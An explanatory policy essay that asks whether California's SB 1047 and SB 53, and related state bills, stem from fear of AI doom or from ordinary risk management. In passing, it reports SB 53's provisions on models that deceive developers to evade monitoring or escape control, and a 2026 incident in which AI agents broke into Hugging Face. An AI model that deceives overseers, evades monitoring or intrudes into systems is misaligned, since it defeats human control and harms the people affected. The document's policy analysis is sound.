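# Doomer Beliefs or Ordinary Risk Management: What Drives Frontier AI Safety Bills

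## The frontier AI safety bills and the meaning of "doomer"

Frontier AI safety bills, some enacted and some only proposed, place safety duties on companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Since capability is hard to measure in a statute, the bills instead use the amount of computation that went into training the model, the cost of that training, or the developer's revenue. California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and in September 2025 he signed a lighter successor, SB 53. New York has since enacted its RAISE Act, and Illinois has its own frontier measure, SB 315.

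Critics of the frontier AI safety bills say that the bills come from people who expect AI to destroy humanity, and make little sense to anyone who doesn't expect this. Supporters reply that the bills contain the sort of precautions that any hazardous industry takes. Other commentators attribute the support to business interests or dislike of the AI companies. Much of this disagreement depends on what the bills contain and what the critics mean by "doomer".

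### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned an existing covered model, by training it further on additional data, took on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A start-up adapting another company's model to legal work would have fallen far below those thresholds. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million condition would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

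The bill's central term was "critical harm", and the definition matters a good deal for the argument about doom. It had four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
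- the same toll from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill does not set a number for "mass casualties". It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

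Before training began, a developer had to have protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by well-resourced hacking groups, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following the protocol. The company would publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

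The shutdown duty was narrower than its name suggests. It covered the training run and the copies under the developer's control. A company that had published its model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves) would not have had to switch off copies running on other people's machines. Before any shutdown, a developer would also have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

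Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The bill's strongest provision barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not say how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. In American law the word usually calls for a judgement about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent, so a developer with good grounds for thinking the danger remote could have released its model.

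The developer had further duties after release. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of model weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters had to find out who was renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and why.

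Liability rested on "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which compares a defendant's conduct with what a careful person would have done in the same position. Under the bill, courts would weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of other developers of similar models, and how seriously the company had investigated the risks. Only the attorney general could sue under these provisions, apart from a separate remedy for mistreated employees. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek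 damages and punitive damages, as well as a court order even if no one had been harmed.

Under the whistleblower provisions, a developer could not prevent employees from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for doing so. The provisions also protected contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on those risks, and applied even when the model was too small to count as covered.

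Earlier drafts went further. The March 2024 version set up a state entity to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August 2024, after objections from AI companies, Wiener accepted amendments in the Assembly. They removed the new regulator, and the final bill instead had a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. The amendments also replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement, added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and ended the attorney general's power to collect civil penalties where a violation had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. Perhaps the most important change was to the standard of conduct, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Giving assurance means vouching for a result, whereas a developer required to take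 care can defend itself by showing that it behaved sensibly, even if something went wrong.

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28, with a final tally of 48 to 16. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that day and Campus Technology reported 45 to 15, probably because Assembly members may add their votes after a roll call. The Senate approved the amended bill on August 29.

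Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using size and cost to decide which models the bill covered. A small model in a hospital or a power grid might do more damage than an expensive one answering routine questions, and SB 1047 would have covered only the expensive one.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

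After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around that report. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treated SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The table compares the final SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

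| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in scope | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
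| Safety plan | Mandatory before training, with tests and shutdown conditions | Mandatory for large developers, who choose most of the content |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest civil penalty on a developer | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

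The core requirement of SB 53 is that a large developer publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the company decides what to commit to on each. An earlier draft did not "prescribe any particular standards", according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, and neither does the enacted version. The state can penalize a company for skipping tests it promised, but a company that promises weak tests and carries them out has probably complied.

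The law protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have, because its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other workers keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute. Unlike SB 1047, the law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The rule exists because a company may run a powerful system on its own computers for months before the public sees it.

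"Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm" as the central term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to harm above the threshold in the table in one of three ways. The first is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

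The draft covered by the July analysis set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. The final bill lowered it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which widened the bill's scope, but other changes narrowed it. A later analysis for the California State Assembly lists new exemptions, simpler disclosure rules and a narrower set of reportable incidents, most of which now require actual harm. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision and the clause on evading control are the parts of the two California bills closest to the fear of an AI system that escapes its makers.

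The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, with Republicans voting in favor, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 to 7, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The Senate's final vote, on September 13, was 29 to 8, according to *CA SB53* (2025) on LegiScan, a service that republishes state legislatures' roll calls.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York was still weighing a bill at the time. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 would all apply only to large frontier developers. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours, as in SB 1047. It takes effect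 on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register with the state from November. SB 53 does not require registration. Illinois SB 315 is another state measure on frontier developers.

### What "doomer" means

"Doomer" began as internet slang for a pessimist about the future. In arguments over AI, it is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction is likely enough to outweigh most other considerations. The related term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

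These p(doom) figures are hard to compare. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen will report different figures if one counts a future in which humans survive under the rule of machines as doom and the other counts only extinction. Figures also depend on the period in question and on whether the speaker assumes that governments will act. A person may put p(doom) at 20 percent if nobody regulates AI but at 5 percent overall, because they expect regulation.

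A larger difficulty is that the label runs together three claims that can come apart.

The word "doomer" can refer to three beliefs. The first is that AI is fairly likely to cause extinction or something equally final. The second is about how this would happen. In the best-known story, engineers build a system much more capable than people, fail to give it the goals they intended, and permanently lose control of it. The third is that governments or companies should halt the development of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold all three in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and readers can easily assume that everyone called a doomer does too.

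Other combinations of these beliefs are also coherent. Someone may think extinction fairly likely but expect it to come from a terrorist with an engineered virus rather than from a rogue AI. An executive may give a high p(doom) and keep building AI because they think a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Another person may put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still favour a halt, because they care about jobs or consider that risk far too high for a commercial product. So a supporter of SB 53 who is a "doomer" in one sense may not be one in the others. None of the California provisions would halt AI development, either. SB 1047 could have kept a particular model off the market, but SB 53 cannot.

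The label "doomer" also blurs the difference between catastrophic and existential risk. In the bills, a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that society would survive. SB 53's definition uses thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Many single airliner crashes kill more than 50 people, and a strong hurricane can cause more than $1 billion in damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The world's population of about eight billion is some 160 million times SB 53's threshold of 50 people. A person can therefore think that the events SB 53 covers are fairly likely over the next decade and that extinction is close to impossible.

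SB 53 sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so an AI system that escaped control and killed everyone would meet the definition, and so would one that killed 60 people. Someone who fears extinction can support the law because it covers the early stages of the disaster they have in mind. The low threshold also makes the law useful to people without that fear, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the law lacked it.

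### Four meanings of "driven by"

When critics say that belief in doom drives these bills, they may mean any of four things. They may be talking about a bill's origins, including who proposed and drafted it, who paid for the campaign, and what those people wanted. They may be talking about its content, and mean that its duties fit an extinction scenario and little else. They may be talking about the beliefs of its wider supporters, including legislators, voters and companies. Or they may be talking about its justification, and mean that its benefits exceed its costs only if the probability of extinction is high.

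Drafting history and funding records help show where a bill came from, and its text shows what it requires. Learning what legislators believe takes surveys and public statements, because a 37 to 0 vote shows broad support but not each senator's reasons. Judging whether a law is justified requires estimating how likely the harms are, how much the law would reduce them and what compliance costs.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A fire marshal with an irrational fear of fire can still write a good sprinkler rule, and we should judge that rule by evidence about fires and sprinklers. A bill with modest, sensible authors may still have burdens that outweigh its benefits. Supporters who expect extinction may back a weak transparency law because it is the most they can get, and that law may be worth having for its effect on cyberattacks while doing almost nothing to prevent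 extinction.

The four are partly related, though. If a provision would be pointless unless extinction were likely, support for it would be some evidence of what its supporters believe. A bill's origins can also be a fair reason to read its text more suspiciously, particularly where it grants powers that might grow. The two California bills differ on such powers. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold each year and issue binding rules for audits, subject to the new board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions, and changing them requires another act of the legislature.

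## The case that belief in AI doom drives the bills

Critics who call the frontier AI safety bills a doomer project have pointed mainly to the bills' origins, especially those of SB 1047. The title of Brian Chau's August 2024 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, sums up their view. Chau described an AI safety movement with hundreds of millions of dollars behind it and backers including Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to Chau, the movement wanted to pause AI research because it expected that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In his account, California's lawmakers heard only the movement's side because most academics and companies saw no reason to lobby them. Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and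 other prominent AI researchers objected only after Wiener had introduced SB 1047.

Chau wrote in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in his newsletter From the New World, that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who were paying the salaries at one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters that had ties to effective altruism, or EA. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them rank AI among the largest threats to humanity. Tan's joke relies on the argument that if a bill's supporters share one unusual belief, that belief probably explains the bill. But the list covered only supporters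 with EA ties, so it doesn't show how many other supporters there were.

The policy writer Dean W. Ball made the fullest version of this argument in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he wrote, politicians were sure they had to act on AI but had little idea how. In his account, nearly all the groups then working on AI policy had doomer leaders and EA funding, and legislators listened to them because nobody else had turned up. The U.S. Senate corrected for this by holding forums with more than 150 participants, including both Max Tegmark, who fears extinction, and Ng, who doesn't. Its AI working group ended up advising against a rush to heavy regulation. California's legislature held no such forums. Wiener turned to CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, and the result was a bill shaped by what Ball called a "doomer echo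 chamber".

### From the salons to the bill

Much of this story is true, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the bill's supporters. A 2024 New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, traced SB 1047 to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. Wiener attended a series of them in 2023 and told the reporters that he then created the bill with input from the lobbying arm of CAIS.

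Wiener gave a similar account on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that people who worked at AI laboratories or had founded start-ups asked to talk to him about safety, and that he went to their dinners and salons. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the companies. A person can share that worry without expecting extinction, and it came partly from inside the industry. But Wiener was speaking after a hard fight in which opponents had used "doomer" as an insult, so he had good reason to recall the milder parts of those conversations.

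Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supported SB 1047. He says someone asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to state senator Scott Wiener. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to Wiener's office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. Alexander describes the bill as a way to make companies reduce the risk of existential catastrophes caused by AI, and he calls his own side "AI doomers." People seldom invent admissions that help their opponents, so his account is good evidence of what the bill's early advocates believed. It is weaker evidence of how the bill was drafted, because apart from the story of the pitch it relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

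The next link is sponsorship. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that back it and often supply much of the wording, while its author is the legislator who introduces it. Trade associations and unions sponsor bills in the same way. Scott Wiener's office named three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California.

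In May 2023, before SB 1047 existed, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Chau quoted it as proof of where the bill came from. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic objected to an earlier version before becoming more supportive. A leader's signature was therefore a poor guide to the company's position on the bill.

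It is less certain how much of the text CAIS wrote. Ball says that it drafted the bill "in all but name". His essay includes no draft or correspondence as evidence, though it refers readers to earlier reporting in the same publication. The Times report describes CAIS's role only as "input". Alexander credits the three sponsors together with much of the detail, and imagines that CAIS supplied the technical expertise. It seems safe to conclude that CAIS had a large part in the safety provisions, but not that it wrote them.

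Ball reports that by the time Wiener approached CAIS, it had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But CAIS also does technical research, and the bill's formal sponsor was its separate lobbying group, the Action Fund. Ball doesn't say how much anyone spent on SB 1047. He quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at CAIS, as saying that it set up the Action Fund after "lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener, so the senator was seeking advisers as well as being sought out by them.

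Ball also connects Open Philanthropy to Wiener through housing. The foundation gave about $5 million to the movement for more home-building, a cause Wiener has championed for years, and $500,000 of it had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of his housing bills. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Wiener's housing allies could have influenced him in either direction on AI. In *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024), the interviewer pointed out that some "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, also supported his housing work.

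Hendrycks also had a possible financial motive, because while the bill was under discussion he co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to AI companies. After the press reported his stake, he announced that he would give it up. Alexander first wrote that the stake was worth about $20 million, but later corrected himself, saying that it was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. If Hendrycks did give up money to keep lobbying, this supports the critics' claim that conviction drove him.

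The legislature's own papers contain stronger evidence than any of the funding figures, because they show directly that some people in Sacramento had extinction in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing in June of that year, opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees. They list among the dangers "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". A page later the staff repeat the phrase in their own argument and call the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The staff also call the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" and find them broadly in line with existing guidelines and with what developers already claimed to do.

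### What the origin establishes

All of this suggests that California probably would not have taken up a bill on frontier models in 2024 without people who feared an AI catastrophe. Wiener, Alexander and Ball agree on this, though they disagree about much else. Legislators have limited time and dozens of AI bills to choose from, so someone had to persuade one of them that models the Assembly staff described as "not yet known to exist" deserved their own bill.

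The bill's origin also helps explain its text, which singled out very large harms and left out the discrimination, fraud and fake images that most people had already encountered. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2024 version already barred a company from beginning to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", would use the model's dangerous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Few people outside the AI safety movement would have thought to include the model itself as a possible cause of harm.

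But a division of labor among bills partly explains the narrow focus on large harms. Wiener told Goldman that other bills before the same legislature dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". That division would have produced a narrow focus even if Wiener had no strong view about extinction.

SB 1047 also covered far fewer models than its sponsor CAIS had wanted. Ball reports that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The bill's threshold was a thousand times higher, and its cost condition narrowed coverage further. Ball cites the lower figure to show what the sponsors really wanted, and it is fair evidence of that. But the higher threshold shows that Wiener or his colleagues were willing to settle for much less. Whether the bill was a first step toward stricter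 rules is a separate question.

The origin matters most because it affects the testimony legislators hear. Few legislators can judge for themselves whether a future model could help someone make a virus, so they rely on experts. If nearly all of those experts belong to a movement that people join because they are worried about AI, legislators will hear higher estimates of the danger than a random sample of informed people would give, even if each witness is honest and competent. This is the sound part of Chau's complaint about "one-sided narratives". It is a reason to check the sponsors' claims against other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

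Wiener says he tried hard to hear the other side. He told Lawfare that he published an outline of the bill in September 2023 solely to collect comments from technology companies, investors, academics and activists. In a later podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he added that he had texted the link to venture capitalists and others he expected to dislike it, and "you could hear a pin drop". He said he also sent a draft to several people who later became opponents, some of whom thought it looked reasonable, but he declined to name them. In February 2024 he told Albergotti that his office had spent nearly a year meeting people with all sorts of views, and that he had discussed the bill with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

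Both sides agree that future opponents were mostly absent in 2023. Among the critics, Ball says that the doomers were "the only ones who showed up", and Chau says that industry and mainstream academics had little reason to engage before SB 1047. The two sides disagree over whether Wiener should have done more to bring those opponents in. It is hard to blame the safety movement for its opponents' silence, but a legislator who hears mostly from one side is still less informed than he should be.

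Ball does not think belief in doom was enough on its own, either. He gives equal weight to California legislators' view of themselves as the country's technology regulators, and quotes Wiener: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." Wiener had acted on net neutrality, an issue unrelated to AI doom, for the same reason.

### The third sponsor

An argument from origin is strongest when all of a bill's originators wanted the same thing, but one of SB 1047's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, had a different aim. Alexander joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". It is the state affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that campaigns to spread economic power more widely.

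Economic Security California Action wanted CalCompute, a publicly run computing cluster on which start-ups, researchers and community groups could build AI systems without renting machines from large technology companies. In its announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and said she hoped a public cluster would lead to advances in medicine and disaster response. The group endorsed safety testing and cybersecurity as "basic precautions" in the release but mentioned neither extinction nor catastrophe. When the Senate passed the bill that May, Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed a future in which technology would serve the public as well as company profits.

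The group's interests also fit some less noticed clauses. The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in June 2024 required developers and operators of computing clusters to publish uniform prices and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully between customers. These rules make sense for someone who worries that a few companies will decide who gets to use the technology, though they do nothing to stop a rogue AI.

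Alexander's explanation is that "someone made some kind of deal" and merged the group's wish list with that of the safety advocates. If he is right, a critic can answer that CalCompute was an extra. Without it, the bill would still have contained the testing, shutdown and liability provisions that alarmed the industry, and the people who asked for them would still have been behind it. That is a reasonable answer about SB 1047's safety duties. But the third sponsor's involvement still rules out the simpler claim that everyone behind the bill backed it because they believed in AI doom, and it is a reason not to infer a coalition's motives from its most talkative member.

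The answer is harder to apply to SB 53. Wiener started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and took the rest from the report of Newsom's working group. He said the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. Economic Security California Action again helped lead the campaign, along with Encode and another AI safety group, and Olle again praised CalCompute. People who feared extinction were still pushing for the law, but others had chosen much of its content.

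### Worried people and sound laws

Even if the critics are right that belief in AI doom drives the bills, the bills' merits are a separate question. Critics often call the feared harms hypothetical, and if they are right, that counts against the bills no matter who wrote them.

Defenders can add that small groups of unusually worried people have started safety laws before. Genetic engineering is a good comparison because there, too, the worry came before any injury. In 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Two years later Harvard planned a laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster, and the city council suspended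 the riskier experiments. It then appointed a board of residents, who heard from scientists on both sides for months. In February 1977 the council followed the board's advice and passed an ordinance that allowed the work, made federal safety guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city and added a few requirements. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, describes these events in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

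The feared epidemics never came, and many biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge. So a law that grew partly out of a mayor's talk of monsters turned out to be modest and easy to live with. The story also gives critics of the AI bills some support, because scientists came to regard the original fears as exaggerated, federal officials relaxed their guidelines, and nobody can show that the ordinance prevented a disaster. One case is also too few to establish how often people with such fears produce sensible rules. The board seems to have mattered in Cambridge because it heard both camps before the council made anything permanent. California had no equivalent until the working group, which came after SB 1047 and before SB 53.

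### "Hoax" and "psyop" in 2026

By September 2026 the charge had widened from a state bill to the whole idea of AI risk. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Two days later President Trump responded on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China.

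His allies had supplied a fuller theory. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. As new warnings spread that month, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested these were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. A simpler explanation is that people alarmed by the same event tend to speak up at the same time without coordinating. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and Amodei gave that attack as one of his reasons for writing.

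The 2026 rhetoric also conflicts with the argument of 2024. Ball and Chau had described doomers as a small circle outside the AI mainstream who could win only because the industry wasn't paying attention. Two years later, leading figures in the industry were giving the warnings themselves. An essay in the newsletter Dossier accounts for this by describing two doomer camps. One consists of sincere ideologues around the effective altruism movement, and the other of companies such as Anthropic that find the message commercially useful. The essay's author thinks most doomers are sincere but believes both camps want to decide who may build AI. That makes the charge against the companies one of business interest. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, though it could equally suggest that they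 are sincere.

Taken literally, the hoax posts don't apply to most of the bills. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters "hoax" referred to the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. A legislator could agree with him and still want AI companies to report cyberattacks.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* described several members of Congress from both parties proposing measures of that kind. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced a bill for outside assessments of AI developers, with a federal power to suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill on finding and controlling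 AI agents, and cited the Hugging Face attack as the reason. The attack is enough to explain that bill without belief in doom. Such belief is a more natural explanation for the permanent ban on "superintelligence" that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the same month. Their summary defined superintelligence partly by its ability to dominate humans or overthrow the government.

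## The case that the bills are ordinary risk management

Supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53 seldom deny that people who fear human extinction from AI helped create the bills. They argue that governments already place similar duties on companies that handle other dangerous things, and that even someone with no opinion about extinction has enough reason to want these duties for AI.

While SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. He pointed to more banal catastrophes that AI might make easier, such as a foreign state taking down critical infrastructure or someone building a biological weapon. Although CAIS had issued its own statement on extinction, his claim was about what the bill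 requires of its supporters, and the text mostly supports it. The clauses on weapons and cyberattacks can apply when a malicious person uses a capable model. Only the clause on models acting with little supervision depends on an AI system doing harm more or less by itself.

### What the companies had promised

Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 simply required companies to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, pointed out in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that leading companies had made such commitments at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. He also thought a law would put competitors on an equal footing, since a careful company would no longer have to worry about rivals that skipped the tests. Wiener's office helped to place the article,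 and Bengio had signed the CAIS statement on extinction, so his support is little evidence of what people unworried about extinction think, though his argument about competition doesn't depend on his view of that risk.

If the companies were already doing these things, it is odd that most of them fought a bill requiring them. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) attributed the opposition to the bill's enforcement provisions. He called SB 1047 a "protocol bill". Each company would write its own safety rules, but outside auditors would review them, and employees could safely report a company that ignored them. He argued that the companies wanted to be able to promise safety without being obliged to provide it. Lessig had represented, without pay, the AI company employees whose open letter appears at the start of the analysis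 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber and nuclear weapons, described the same division of work in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*. He wrote that the industry would propose its own view of reasonable care and the government would make sure companies followed it. He conceded that the industry's objections weren't frivolous and that the bill would probably need further amendment, but he still wanted Newsom to sign it. Opponents would then have a reason to help repair it, while after a veto they would have little reason to work on an alternative. He also argued that a veto would signal that no regulation of AI was acceptable until a catastrophe had happened. That was too pessimistic, since California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto. He was more accurate about incentives, because SB 53 required much less of the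 companies.

Wiener undersold the bill with the word "simply," because turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty means that a company that breaks it risks a lawsuit rather than just embarrassment. The promises were also weaker than he implied. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

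These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the grading involved a good deal of judgement. Still, the vagueness of the voluntary policies supports Wiener's case for a law. But SB 53 largely just holds companies to those policies, which weakens his case, since ordinary risk management in a hazardous industry requires more.

### Reasonable care

Lessig's main legal argument concerned SB 1047's standard of conduct. He asked which American industry may release a product that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties and face neither regulation nor liability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, likewise called reasonable care "the default standard in common law" when he summarized the final amendments in *Guide to SB 1047*. On this view, the bill wrote down a duty that courts would have applied after a disaster anyway.

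That defence fits the final bill much better than the first version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the early bill relied on a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, even after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Few manufacturers could rule out their product one day helping a criminal. Critics who formed their opinion in spring 2024 were objecting to a more unusual law than the one Lessig defended in August.

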